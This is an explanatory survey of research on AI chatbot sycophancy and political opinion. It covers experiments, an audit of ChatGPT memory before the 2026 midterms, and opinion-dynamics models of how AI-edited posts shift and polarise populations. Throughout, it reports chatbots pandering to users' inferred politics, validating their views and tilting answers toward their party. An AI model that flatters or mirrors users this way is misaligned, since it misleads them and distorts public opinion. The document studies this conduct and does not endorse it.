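Models can often infer people's politics without being told. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Pandering* by having AI-generated characters talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The characters had political views but never named their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards endorsing the character's initial view. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives and expressed different levels of confidence in identical factual claims. The effect was strongest with extreme and confrontational characters, and such people are probably rarer among real users than such characters were in the experiment.

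Memory lets a chatbot carry what it infers about a user's views from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered partisan statements into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers changed with the politics it could infer from the statements. Researchers at Penn State found that a model became most agreeable when it stored a short profile of the user, and that it mirrored the user's political views more when it could infer them accurately. In a study of nine leading models, Kelley and Riedl (2026) report that personalisation increases "affective alignment", or emotional agreement, but that its effect on a model's independence of judgement depends on the role the model plays.

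A chatbot that mirrors Nadia's views changes the position it takes. This differs from the personalised persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found to add little, in which chatbots used information about the user to choose arguments for a position the researchers had fixed.

### Real ChatGPT accounts before the midterms

An invented user's memory contains only what a researcher put there. Researchers at Princeton instead recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and tested the users' own accounts between 31 October and 3 November 2026. According to CITP Blog, a browser extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring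 the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even without memory, so the researchers compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers without memory. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations of difference, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which put the answers given to Democrats and those given to Republicans about 0.2 standard deviations further apart.

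ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Its sources and tone stayed much the same. The slant seems to have come from emphasis, as in the strike summaries, and few users would notice it because they see only their own version.

The researchers call these results preliminary. The evidence that memory alters answers (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it tilts them towards the user's party (p < 0.05). The audit also measured only the text of the answers, not how it affected readers, and a shift this small in one answer would probably affect its reader very little.

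The shift is much smaller than in the Brazilian study, but the tasks differed. Soares and colleagues told each model the user's politics and required a rating. In the audit, ChatGPT had only what was stored in its memory, which for many people may have little to do with politics, and most of the questions asked for information. The audit probably also understates how much real answers differ, because every participant sent identical questions, which removes any effect of wording. Even with memory off, the model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so the answers used for comparison may also be personalised.

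A company could reduce this slant by having its chatbot use less personal information. Sarah Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million AI responses about the 2024 US election, suggests in Fortune (2025) that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop from there. This would keep remembered information about the user from slanting the first answer, but the model could still go along with whatever the user said next.

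### How agreement can mislead a rational person

An agreeable answer can mislead someone even if nothing in it is false. Batista and Griffiths show this with a mathematical model of a user who weighs evidence perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

Nadia and Paul can stand in for two such users. She is 60% sure that strikes usually pay off for drivers, and he is 60% sure that they don't. If she is right, let 60% of past strikes have been successful, and if he is right, 40%. A successful strike is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if Nadia is right as if Paul is. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, uses it to revise the odds:

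new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Nadia starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The chatbot tells her about three successful strikes, each of which multiplies her odds by 1.5:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.06

Odds of 5.06 to 1 correspond to a probability of 5.06/6.06, so Nadia is now about 83.5% sure. Paul, who hears about three failed strikes, now gives her belief a probability of 16.5%. Their chats have widened the gap between them from 20 points (60% against 40%) to 67 points, although neither knows any more about how strikes usually end.

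A fair sample would have prevented this. If Nadia and Paul had both heard about the same three randomly chosen strikes, and two had succeeded, the failure would have cancelled out one of the successes. Nadia's confidence in her belief would have risen to 69% and Paul's confidence in it to 50%, a gap of 19 points. With enough random examples, both would approach the truth.

Nadia's only mistake is her assumption about where the examples came from. If she realised that the chatbot would have found three successes for her whoever was right, she would give them a likelihood ratio of 1 and stay at 60%.

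Batista and Griffiths also prove a result about whole populations. They assume that people put forward each belief as often as the evidence so far warrants, and that the chatbot draws its examples from the world as each user imagines it. After one example, then,

average belief after the chat = average belief before the chat

People as a group see each kind of example exactly as often as their existing beliefs predict, so upward and downward revisions cancel out. But a person who keeps asking about the same belief grows steadily surer of it. United Nations University describes a related model in which the user also responds to each validation with a bolder version of the idea, and the chatbot validates that too.

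### A puzzle with three numbers

To test the idea on people, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1. All the sequences that the researchers specified fit the true rule. A person who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12 from a chatbot told to confirm the guess and 2-8-14 from one told to contradict it.

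| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still didn't find it, but their confidence fell sharply, so they knew they had failed. The difference between confirming sequences (8.4%) and contradicting sequences (14.1%) could be due to chance.

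Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a number puzzle is very different from politics. People don't have long-held views about the sequence 2-4-6. All participants also began with the same clue, so many probably became more confident in similar wrong answers. The experiment shows false certainty, but it can't show whether disagreement grows between people who started with opposing views.

### Chatbots that validate or challenge political views

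*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second with one that questioned their views, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

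*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points compared with the control group, and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that challenged their views made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points and also lowered certainty. If people on both sides of an issue shifted by these amounts, the validating chatbot would widen the gap between them by a little over 5 points, and the challenging chatbot would narrow it by between 4 and 5.

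The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. This is the most important result for everyday use, since few people tell a chatbot to validate everything they say.

In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people whose chatbot validated them ended up with more extreme views than people whose chatbot disagreed. Without facts there was no such difference. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the selection of facts changed opinions. This fits Batista and Griffiths' model, in which the harm also comes from the choice of examples and would be the same without any flattery.

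### Why ordinary chatbots brought decisions closer together

An economics experiment found that ordinary chatbots can reduce differences between people even while taking their side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

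The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users more than it criticised them in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings. That gap was 1.03 standard deviations among people who decided alone, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed (82%) expected sycophantic advice to push decisions apart.

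With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared, falling to a statistically insignificant 0.03. So sycophancy works against agreement between people, but even this much did not drive them further apart than deciding alone did.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it still passed on useful information. It raised opposing points more than a third of the time, and it made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. They also suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, as Nadia would if she gave her three examples less weight. Two findings support this. Decisions converged more among people who used AI at least once a week, and decisions stopped converging when the chatbot flattered people more than usual. Neither finding is conclusive, since frequent users may differ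 from other people in many ways.

Most of the decisions were unfamiliar and had little to do with party loyalty, so they may be easier to influence than opinions on abortion. But in Rathje and colleagues' experiments on divisive political issues, the ordinary chatbot had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were, and Hewitt and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were as far apart after ordinary chats as before. In these experiments, people's positions moved apart only when researchers had told the chatbot to take the user's side. The ordinary chatbot in the number puzzle did raise people's confidence, but the puzzle didn't call for counterarguments, whereas a chatbot discussing a real issue usually mentions several.

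These conversations were all short, so they can't rule out the possibility that, over months, a chatbot with a memory of Nadia's earlier conversations would increasingly reinforce her views.

### Whether people want more agreement

If users reward agreement, companies might make future chatbots more sycophantic than the ones in these experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) see a real danger of this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, though they studied personal conflicts rather than politics. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, an agreeable chatbot made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends than one that disagreed. Participants still trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

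Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to challenging ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and Rathje compared agreement with disagreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a lot of agreement with even more, so the results are consistent if people like about as much agreement as chatbots already offer. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) also found that agreement from an already friendly chatbot made it seem less authentic and lowered trust.

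There is little sign so far that companies are making chatbots more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but none did so as strongly as the extra-sycophantic version, and there was no upward trend since 2024.

People can also get more agreement by choosing a chatbot that shares their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that, when given a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked a left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked a right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates also picked the left-leaning one, so shared politics wasn't the only reason for people's choices.

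A company that made its chatbot disagree with users more often would risk a reputation for bias. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If a chatbot told Nadia about failed strikes and Paul about successful ones, both might accuse it of taking sides. Dias recommends that users ask for arguments for and against whatever they are discussing. This is free and doesn't depend on the company, but people who don't notice that their question is one-sided have little reason to do it.

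## How small shifts add up across a population

People pass their opinions on to one another, so a shift that starts with a chatbot can reach people who never use one. Experiments on individual readers and writers can't measure this spread, so researchers study it with mathematical models.

### Why a shared leaning does not cancel out

Suppose 10,000 people in the city each ask a friend to improve a post about the bus strike. Every friend tilts the post towards their own view, typically by 5 points out of 100, but some favour the drivers and others the passengers. If the friends' leanings are unrelated, most of the tilt cancels out, and what remains shrinks with the square root of the number of people:

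typical tilt of the average post = 5 / √10,000 = 0.05 points

If all 10,000 people instead use the same language model, and it tilts every post 2.5 points towards the drivers, the average post also moves 2.5 points. The shift would be the same with 10 million people. The model is only half as biased as a typical friend, but it moves the city's average post 50 times as far.

Real friends' leanings cancel out less completely, because people in one city read the same newspapers and hear the same rumours. Competition between AI companies also does less to balance out their models' slants than it might, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families slanted posts in largely similar directions.

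### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the best-known model of how opinions spread in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, they revise it by averaging the opinion they started with and the opinions they hear from people they know:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion heard

In symbols, for person i in round t,

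xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. The number λ is stubbornness. Somebody with λ = 1 never moves, and somebody with λ = 0 simply follows other people. (Some authors reverse the symbol. In *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, λ is how easily a person gives way.)

Suppose Tom starts at 0.3 on the drivers' right to strike, his neighbours average 0.6, and his stubbornness is 0.3. After one round he is at 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51. He mixes in his original 0.3 again in every later round, so his starting opinion keeps influencing him, which is why people in the model usually go on disagreeing. In the older DeGroot model, where nobody is stubborn, everyone in a connected network normally ends up with the same opinion.

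The model has some support from experiments. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's claim that no other framework of this kind has gone through a consistent series of tests on people. Friedkin is not a neutral judge of his own model, but Tsirtsis and colleagues also cite studies by other researchers, including one of the negotiations over the Paris climate agreement. This evidence does not show that the model can predict the opinions of millions of strangers on a social network about an issue such as abortion.

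### Adding an AI between speaker and listener

Tsirtsis and colleagues add one step. Before anyone hears an opinion, an AI alters it, as a tool that improves posts might do. In the simplest version,

opinion heard = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The AI's neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that it keeps. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, a post at 0.45 becomes 0.475 and a post at 0.9 becomes 0.88. The AI makes most posts more favourable but makes those above 0.7 less so.

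Putting this into the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gives

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) [m Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − m) ν]

The last term is the same in every round. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes their mind.

### How the network amplifies the bias

Take a city whose average opinion starts at a₀ = 0.45. If the AI edited everyone's starting opinion once, the average would move by

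B = (1 − m)(ν − a₀) = 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. In the first round, people with λ = 0.3 take on 70% of it, so the average rises by only 0.0175. Their next posts start from these slightly higher opinions, and the AI raises those posts as well. The average keeps rising, by less each time, until the pull of people's starting opinions balances the AI's push.

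To find where it stops, average the update rule over the whole city. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average opinion heard before editing is just the city's average. Once that average has settled at a value a,

a = λa₀ + (1 − λ)[ma + (1 − m)ν]

Subtracting a₀ from both sides gives

a − a₀ = (1 − λ)[m(a − a₀) + B]

and collecting the terms in a − a₀ gives

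a − a₀ = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × B

Without the AI the average would have stayed at a₀, so the AI accounts for the whole difference. The fraction in front of B is the amplification factor. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9 it is 0.7/0.37 = 1.89, and the one-off bias of 0.025 becomes a lasting shift of about 0.047. The result depends heavily on stubbornness:

| Stubbornness λ | Amplification factor | Lasting shift | Final average |
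|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.55 | 0.164 | 0.614 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.118 | 0.568 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.047 | 0.497 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.023 | 0.473 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.453 |

In the first row, an edit of 2.5 points out of 100 eventually moves a city from leaning against the drivers to leaning clearly in favour of them. In the last two rows, the network shrinks the bias. The factor exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which for m = 0.9 means a stubbornness below about 0.47. The average can never pass the AI's neutral point, so the city would stop at 0.7 even if nobody were stubborn.

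It is uncertain which row comes closest to real politics. A λ of 0.3 means that people move 70% of the way from their starting opinion to whatever they hear. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a persuasive 200-word message moved people by about 6 points out of 100. For somebody in the middle of the scale, that is roughly 12% of the distance to full agreement, which would suggest a λ near 0.9. Friends whom people hear from every day surely have more influence than one such message, so 0.9 is probably too high for a close community, though it may not be far off for opinions on abortion.

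The formula also requires several things that rarely hold exactly:

- Everyone is equally stubborn.
- Everyone's influence on others adds up to the same total. This is true of friends who weigh each other's opinions equally, but not of a network with celebrities.
- The AI edits everything that everybody hears, always with the same m and ν, and m lies between 0 and 1.

The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which could be an evening or a month. The average completes 90% of its eventual shift within five rounds at λ = 0.3, and in about 15 at λ = 0.05. If people's views on a strike change for other reasons in the meantime, the full shift may never happen.

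### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in computer simulations. They used the real connections among 81,306 Twitter users, with about 1.8 million follower links, and repeated the work on smaller Facebook and larger Google Plus networks. They invented the users' opinions, starting each user near 0.25 or 0.75, and varied their stubbornness slightly. They based the AI's effect on the changes Google's Gemma 3 12B had actually made when editing posts, which do not follow the simple formula. A fixed share of users had the AI edit every post, and the rest never used it.

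In one simulation about abortion, 40% of users started out in favour. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion. As the share of AI users rose, the average became more favourable, matching the slant of Gemma's edits. The long-run average moved further on topics where the model's edits were more biased. On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, the average opinion settled even though some users' opinions never did.

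With 60% of users letting the AI edit their posts, the lasting shift on abortion reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. This is the highest ratio among many combinations of settings in the paper, and a high ratio doesn't imply a large shift. In the simple formula with λ = 0.05, an AI that preserves 99% of each opinion has an amplification factor of 16, but its one-off bias is so small that the lasting shift is only 0.04. An AI that preserves 90% has a lower factor of 6.6 but shifts opinion four times as far.

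The absolute shift was largest when users were not very stubborn and almost evenly split, with the AI favouring the smaller side. Other assumptions also tend to enlarge the effect: AI users never undo an edit, readers take the edited opinion at face value, and no newspaper, election campaign or conversation outside the network pulls people back. The simulations also treat the classifiers' confidence scores as if they were opinions.

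In one variant of their model, Tsirtsis and colleagues let people become less stubborn when their contacts disagreed with them, and less likely to use AI when their own opinions were far from the middle. The long-run average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when stubbornness changed less and when people with opinions far from the middle gave up AI more readily. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect from the main model. One possible reason is that they are final averages, not comparisons between each simulation and one without AI, so they may include changes that the AI did not cause.

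### Two groups that hear only themselves

The following calculation extends the model to two groups, because the formula for the average doesn't cover polarisation. This extension is not from Tsirtsis and colleagues' paper.

Suppose the drivers' supporters and opponents hear only members of their own group, through the same AI. Each group's average then follows the equation for a single city. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes ν and leaves

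final gap = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)m) × starting gap

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.3/0.37 = 0.81 of its original size, even though the two groups never speak to each other. If they start at 0.30 and 0.70 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7, the first group ends at about 0.38 and the second stays at 0.70. The slanted AI brings the groups closer together because it is the one neighbour they share.

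An AI that exaggerates each side's view pushes the groups further apart. Röttger and colleagues found that AI rewriting made authors seem more extreme, and chatbots that mirror their users could do something similar. This corresponds to an m above 1, which the original model excludes. With m = 1.1 and a neutral point of 0.5, a post at 0.30 becomes 0.28 and a post at 0.70 becomes 0.72. One round of editing widens the distance between posts by a tenth, but the lasting gap between the groups grows by a factor of 0.3/0.23 = 1.30. If people are much less stubborn (λ = 0.05), the exaggeration compounds. There is then no point of balance, and both groups drift until they reach the ends of the scale.

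Few groups are this isolated. If a share s of what each group hears comes from the other side, the m in the formula becomes m(1 − 2s). The table gives the final gap as a multiple of the starting gap, with λ = 0.3.

| What people hear | No AI (m = 1) | AI pulls everyone towards one point (m = 0.9) | AI exaggerates each side (m = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own group | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
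| One-fifth from the other group | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

When a fifth of all conversation crosses the divide, the gap roughly halves regardless of what the AI does. In this model, an AI that changed who people talk to could affect polarisation more than one that slanted what they say.

### An experiment on who talks to whom

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested whether AI writing help can change whom people choose to talk with. They recruited 711 Americans for 80 online sessions of four rounds each. In each round, people discussed a divisive topic in groups of three or four for three minutes, then chose whether to stay, join another group or start a new one.

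In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the user's own view, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In others, it also used the other members' views, with instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. Huq and colleagues call this relational assistance. A third set of sessions had no AI.

Segregation was measured as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group, which is higher when people are grouped with those who agree with them. Relational assistance lowered this correlation by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1, while in the sessions without AI it stayed level or rose slightly. The self-centred suggestions didn't change it significantly, but with them the average opinions of different groups moved apart faster than without AI.

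Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stated position, so the difference came from who stayed with whom. About a third of people left their group after each round, with or without AI. Without AI, people's messages became less friendly as the disagreement around them grew, but with relational assistance they stayed about as friendly. Groups that exchanged many friendly messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. The AI wrote 37% of the messages in these sessions. A quarter of participants never used its suggestions, but those who relied on it most also wrote the most, so its tone was prominent in the conversation.

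Simply telling people to acknowledge others' points and find common ground made their messages slightly friendlier but did not reduce segregation. Huq and colleagues ran these sessions at least nine months after the others, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison between the randomly assigned conditions.

The result is better evidence of what a company could build than of what existing tools do. An ordinary writing assistant is not instructed to seek common ground with the reader or to be divisive. The participants were also strangers who could leave a group with one click, and they talked for twelve minutes in total. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen model, more mixed groups would gradually narrow the gap in opinions, but the experiment was too short to test that.

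### When models learn from opinions they have shaped

In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, the AI never changes. In practice, developers keep training new language models on recent text, including posts that earlier ones helped to write, so a new model could learn an earlier model's slant as if it were independent public opinion.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this loop with a version of the DeGroot model. Each person starts with a little information about some fact, then learns from their contacts and from an AI that trains on everyone's current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the researchers ask how close the shared belief comes to the average of the original information. The population has a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves, so the majority's information counts for too much even without the AI.

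If the AI retrains quickly, it picks up this distortion and feeds it back. Every realistic choice of training data then fails to improve on having no AI in at least some of the networks and usage patterns that Acemoglu and colleagues consider. With slow retraining, some choices improve on it in all of them. Training data that heavily favours the majority makes things worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more separate. For a majority twice the size of the minority, this happens when the majority, which is 67% of the population, supplies more than 80% of the training weight. Giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but can backfire when the groups are either well mixed or very separate.

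The paper also supports the concern about everybody using the same AI. In the paper's model, having several local sources, each drawing on the people who know its subject best, always improves learning. Replacing them with a single global AI makes people worse informed on at least one subject. This result partly follows from the assumption that each local source draws on the right people. It also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as how many passengers a strike affects, and not to whether drivers should be allowed to strike.

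Feedback can also bring opinions together when each person sees personalised content. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, model a platform that predicts each user's opinion and shows them matching content. The platform learns a user's opinion after neighbours have influenced it, so the content it shows is slightly closer to the neighbours' views than the user's original opinion was. The user starts the next round from there, and the user's original opinion gradually has less influence. The stronger the platform's influence, the smaller the final spread of opinions. The paper proves this for symmetrical networks, where the average opinion stays the same.

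That outcome depends on a connected network and a platform that only predicts. When Wu and colleagues simulated a platform that steered 10% of users towards one view, the effect also reached a person who ignored the platform, and it grew each time the platform was retrained. Their model covers recommendation systems in general, not language models specifically.

A personal assistant could instead keep people's values from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model assistants that learn their users' values and pull them back towards what they valued earlier. This works much like extra stubbornness, except that the values users are pulled towards change as the assistant updates its picture of them. If circumstances change quickly, a strong pull leaves people with outdated values, and they go on trusting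 the assistant because it still agrees with them. By the same logic, the assistant should make its users harder to shift in any direction, including towards another model's slant.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, offer the bleakest model, in which people become certain of something false. A user tells the AI what she believes, the AI learns it and repeats it, and she takes the repetition as independent confirmation. She then reports her belief with more confidence, and the AI learns that too. The group settles on a false belief whenever

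number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

With 100 users, both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1 to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it looks. Fact-checking, and anything the AI learns from sources other than users, would also weaken the loop.

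Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some GPT releases and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, but in other cases it increased. A new version can also attract different users or be useful for different tasks, and either could narrow the range of messages without changing what anyone believes.

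## Whether the result is more polarisation or less

Mathematical models can show how AI might move a population's opinions, but not which way it is moving them. In the calculation with two groups, an AI that pulled everybody towards one point narrowed the gap between them, and one that exaggerated each side's views widened it. Researchers disagree about which of these is closer to what chatbots do. The evidence comes mainly from simulated conversations, Reddit comments and short experiments.

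### The case for convergence

Chatbots may reduce polarisation, according to Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Every chatbot he tested steered conversations away from the extremes. Grok steered them towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's model steered them towards the centre-left. Grok would therefore give a hardline conservative a more moderate view than their own, but it would give most people a view further to the right than theirs. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism. Belief in these theories is more common among people who post on social media than in the population as a whole.

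These results describe what chatbots say, not what users come to believe. The users were language models playing the part of people. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that each chatbot discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, several times each. According to the critic James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch gave half of the simulated users opinions based on the survey data, and then estimated each user's position after the chat with a fixed formula:

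new position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

If the chatbot gives everybody the same answer, this formula narrows the gap between users by a fifth, whatever the answer is. The formula also predicts that most flattery will moderate users' views. Suppose two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot leans towards each user's side, answering at 30 for the first and 70 for the second. They end at 14 and 86, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 72. It could grow only if the chatbot's answers were further apart than the users' own views. But a real person at 90 who gets an answer at 70 may take it as agreement and become more certain.

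Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues of chatbots built to persuade, which doesn't show how much an ordinary chat changes anyone's views. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimated effect, but a smaller weight would not reverse its direction. He also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. This is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that chatbots still gave hardliners on both sides more moderate answers when they had information about the users' politics.

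Burn-Murdoch calls chatbots "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the philosopher Dan Williams. In an essay from the same month, Williams argues that social media shifted power from experts to the public, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He builds on an idea from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who, according to Hvylya, thinks language models bring people's sense of reality closer together.

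Williams bases his argument on commercial incentives. Social media companies earn money from attention, and division attracts attention. AI companies also seek profit, but they sell an assistant, and customers have little use for one that is often wrong. They therefore have a reason to make their models accurate even if they care nothing about public debate, and on factual questions accuracy usually means following the experts. Williams accepts that experts can be biased and that reliance on a few models could reduce the variety of views, and he describes his argument as highly speculative.

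The argument works better for facts than for values. A company that sells accurate answers has a reason to correct someone who thinks vaccines cause autism. It has no similar reason to prefer one of the two strike summaries, since both are accurate and no expert can settle whether bus drivers should be allowed to strike.

### The reply about advertising and flattery

AI companies' incentives may be changing. Brady and Finkel pointed out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (June 2026) that OpenAI had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT the previous winter and was soon earning from them at an annual rate of more than $100 million. Google had told advertisers that Gemini would show advertisements too.

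William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarisation at Northwestern University, worry that a company paid for attention will gradually keep whatever brings users back, and that flattery does this more reliably than disagreement. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but they think this does not address the problem. They compare it with Facebook, which in 2009 began sorting posts by popularity instead of by date to get people to spend more time on the site, with polarisation as a by-product.

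One survey suggests that chatbots challenge people's beliefs less than social media does. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes the survey, which the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, conducted with more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. Social media was nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make people doubt their beliefs, and 77% of participants wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. But these findings are self-reported, and doubting a belief doesn't always mean being better informed, since the doubt may come from a conspiracy theory on social media.

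The comparison with social media is also imperfect. Angry posts earn likes and shares, but a private chat has no audience to reward anger. Search engines have relied on advertising for decades and still need to return useful results. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024, and their participants liked an extra-flattering chatbot slightly less than an ordinary one. However, advertising in chatbots is too new for those results to show its effect. A better test would be to send the same political questions every few months to a chatbot's free version with advertisements and its paid version without them.

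A third possibility is that chatbots will change little in either direction. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will go on reading little political news, and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale.

### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

The main study of what real people wrote found that political comments moved further apart but became less hostile. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors in r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers compared the three months before that date with the three months after it, and subtracted the change over the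 same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns:

effect = (after − before in 2022–23) − (after − before in 2021–22)

The researchers scored slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans used more often in speeches to Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" and "affordable care act" move a comment's score towards −1 (liberal), while "gas prices" and "voter id laws" move it towards +1 (conservative). They classed commenters as liberal, neutral or conservative by their average score between June and the start of December 2021.

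By this calculation, ChatGPT's release moved liberal authors' comments 0.0030 in the liberal direction and conservative authors' comments 0.0026 in the conservative direction, and hardly moved neutral authors' comments. Each shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues call the shifts substantial because either would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but at least half of all comments scored 0, so even a tiny change moves a comment past many others.

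Hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations in both groups. The researchers measured it by how close a comment's words were in meaning to "hate". Toxicity, scored by a model trained on human ratings, fell by less than 0.01 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.
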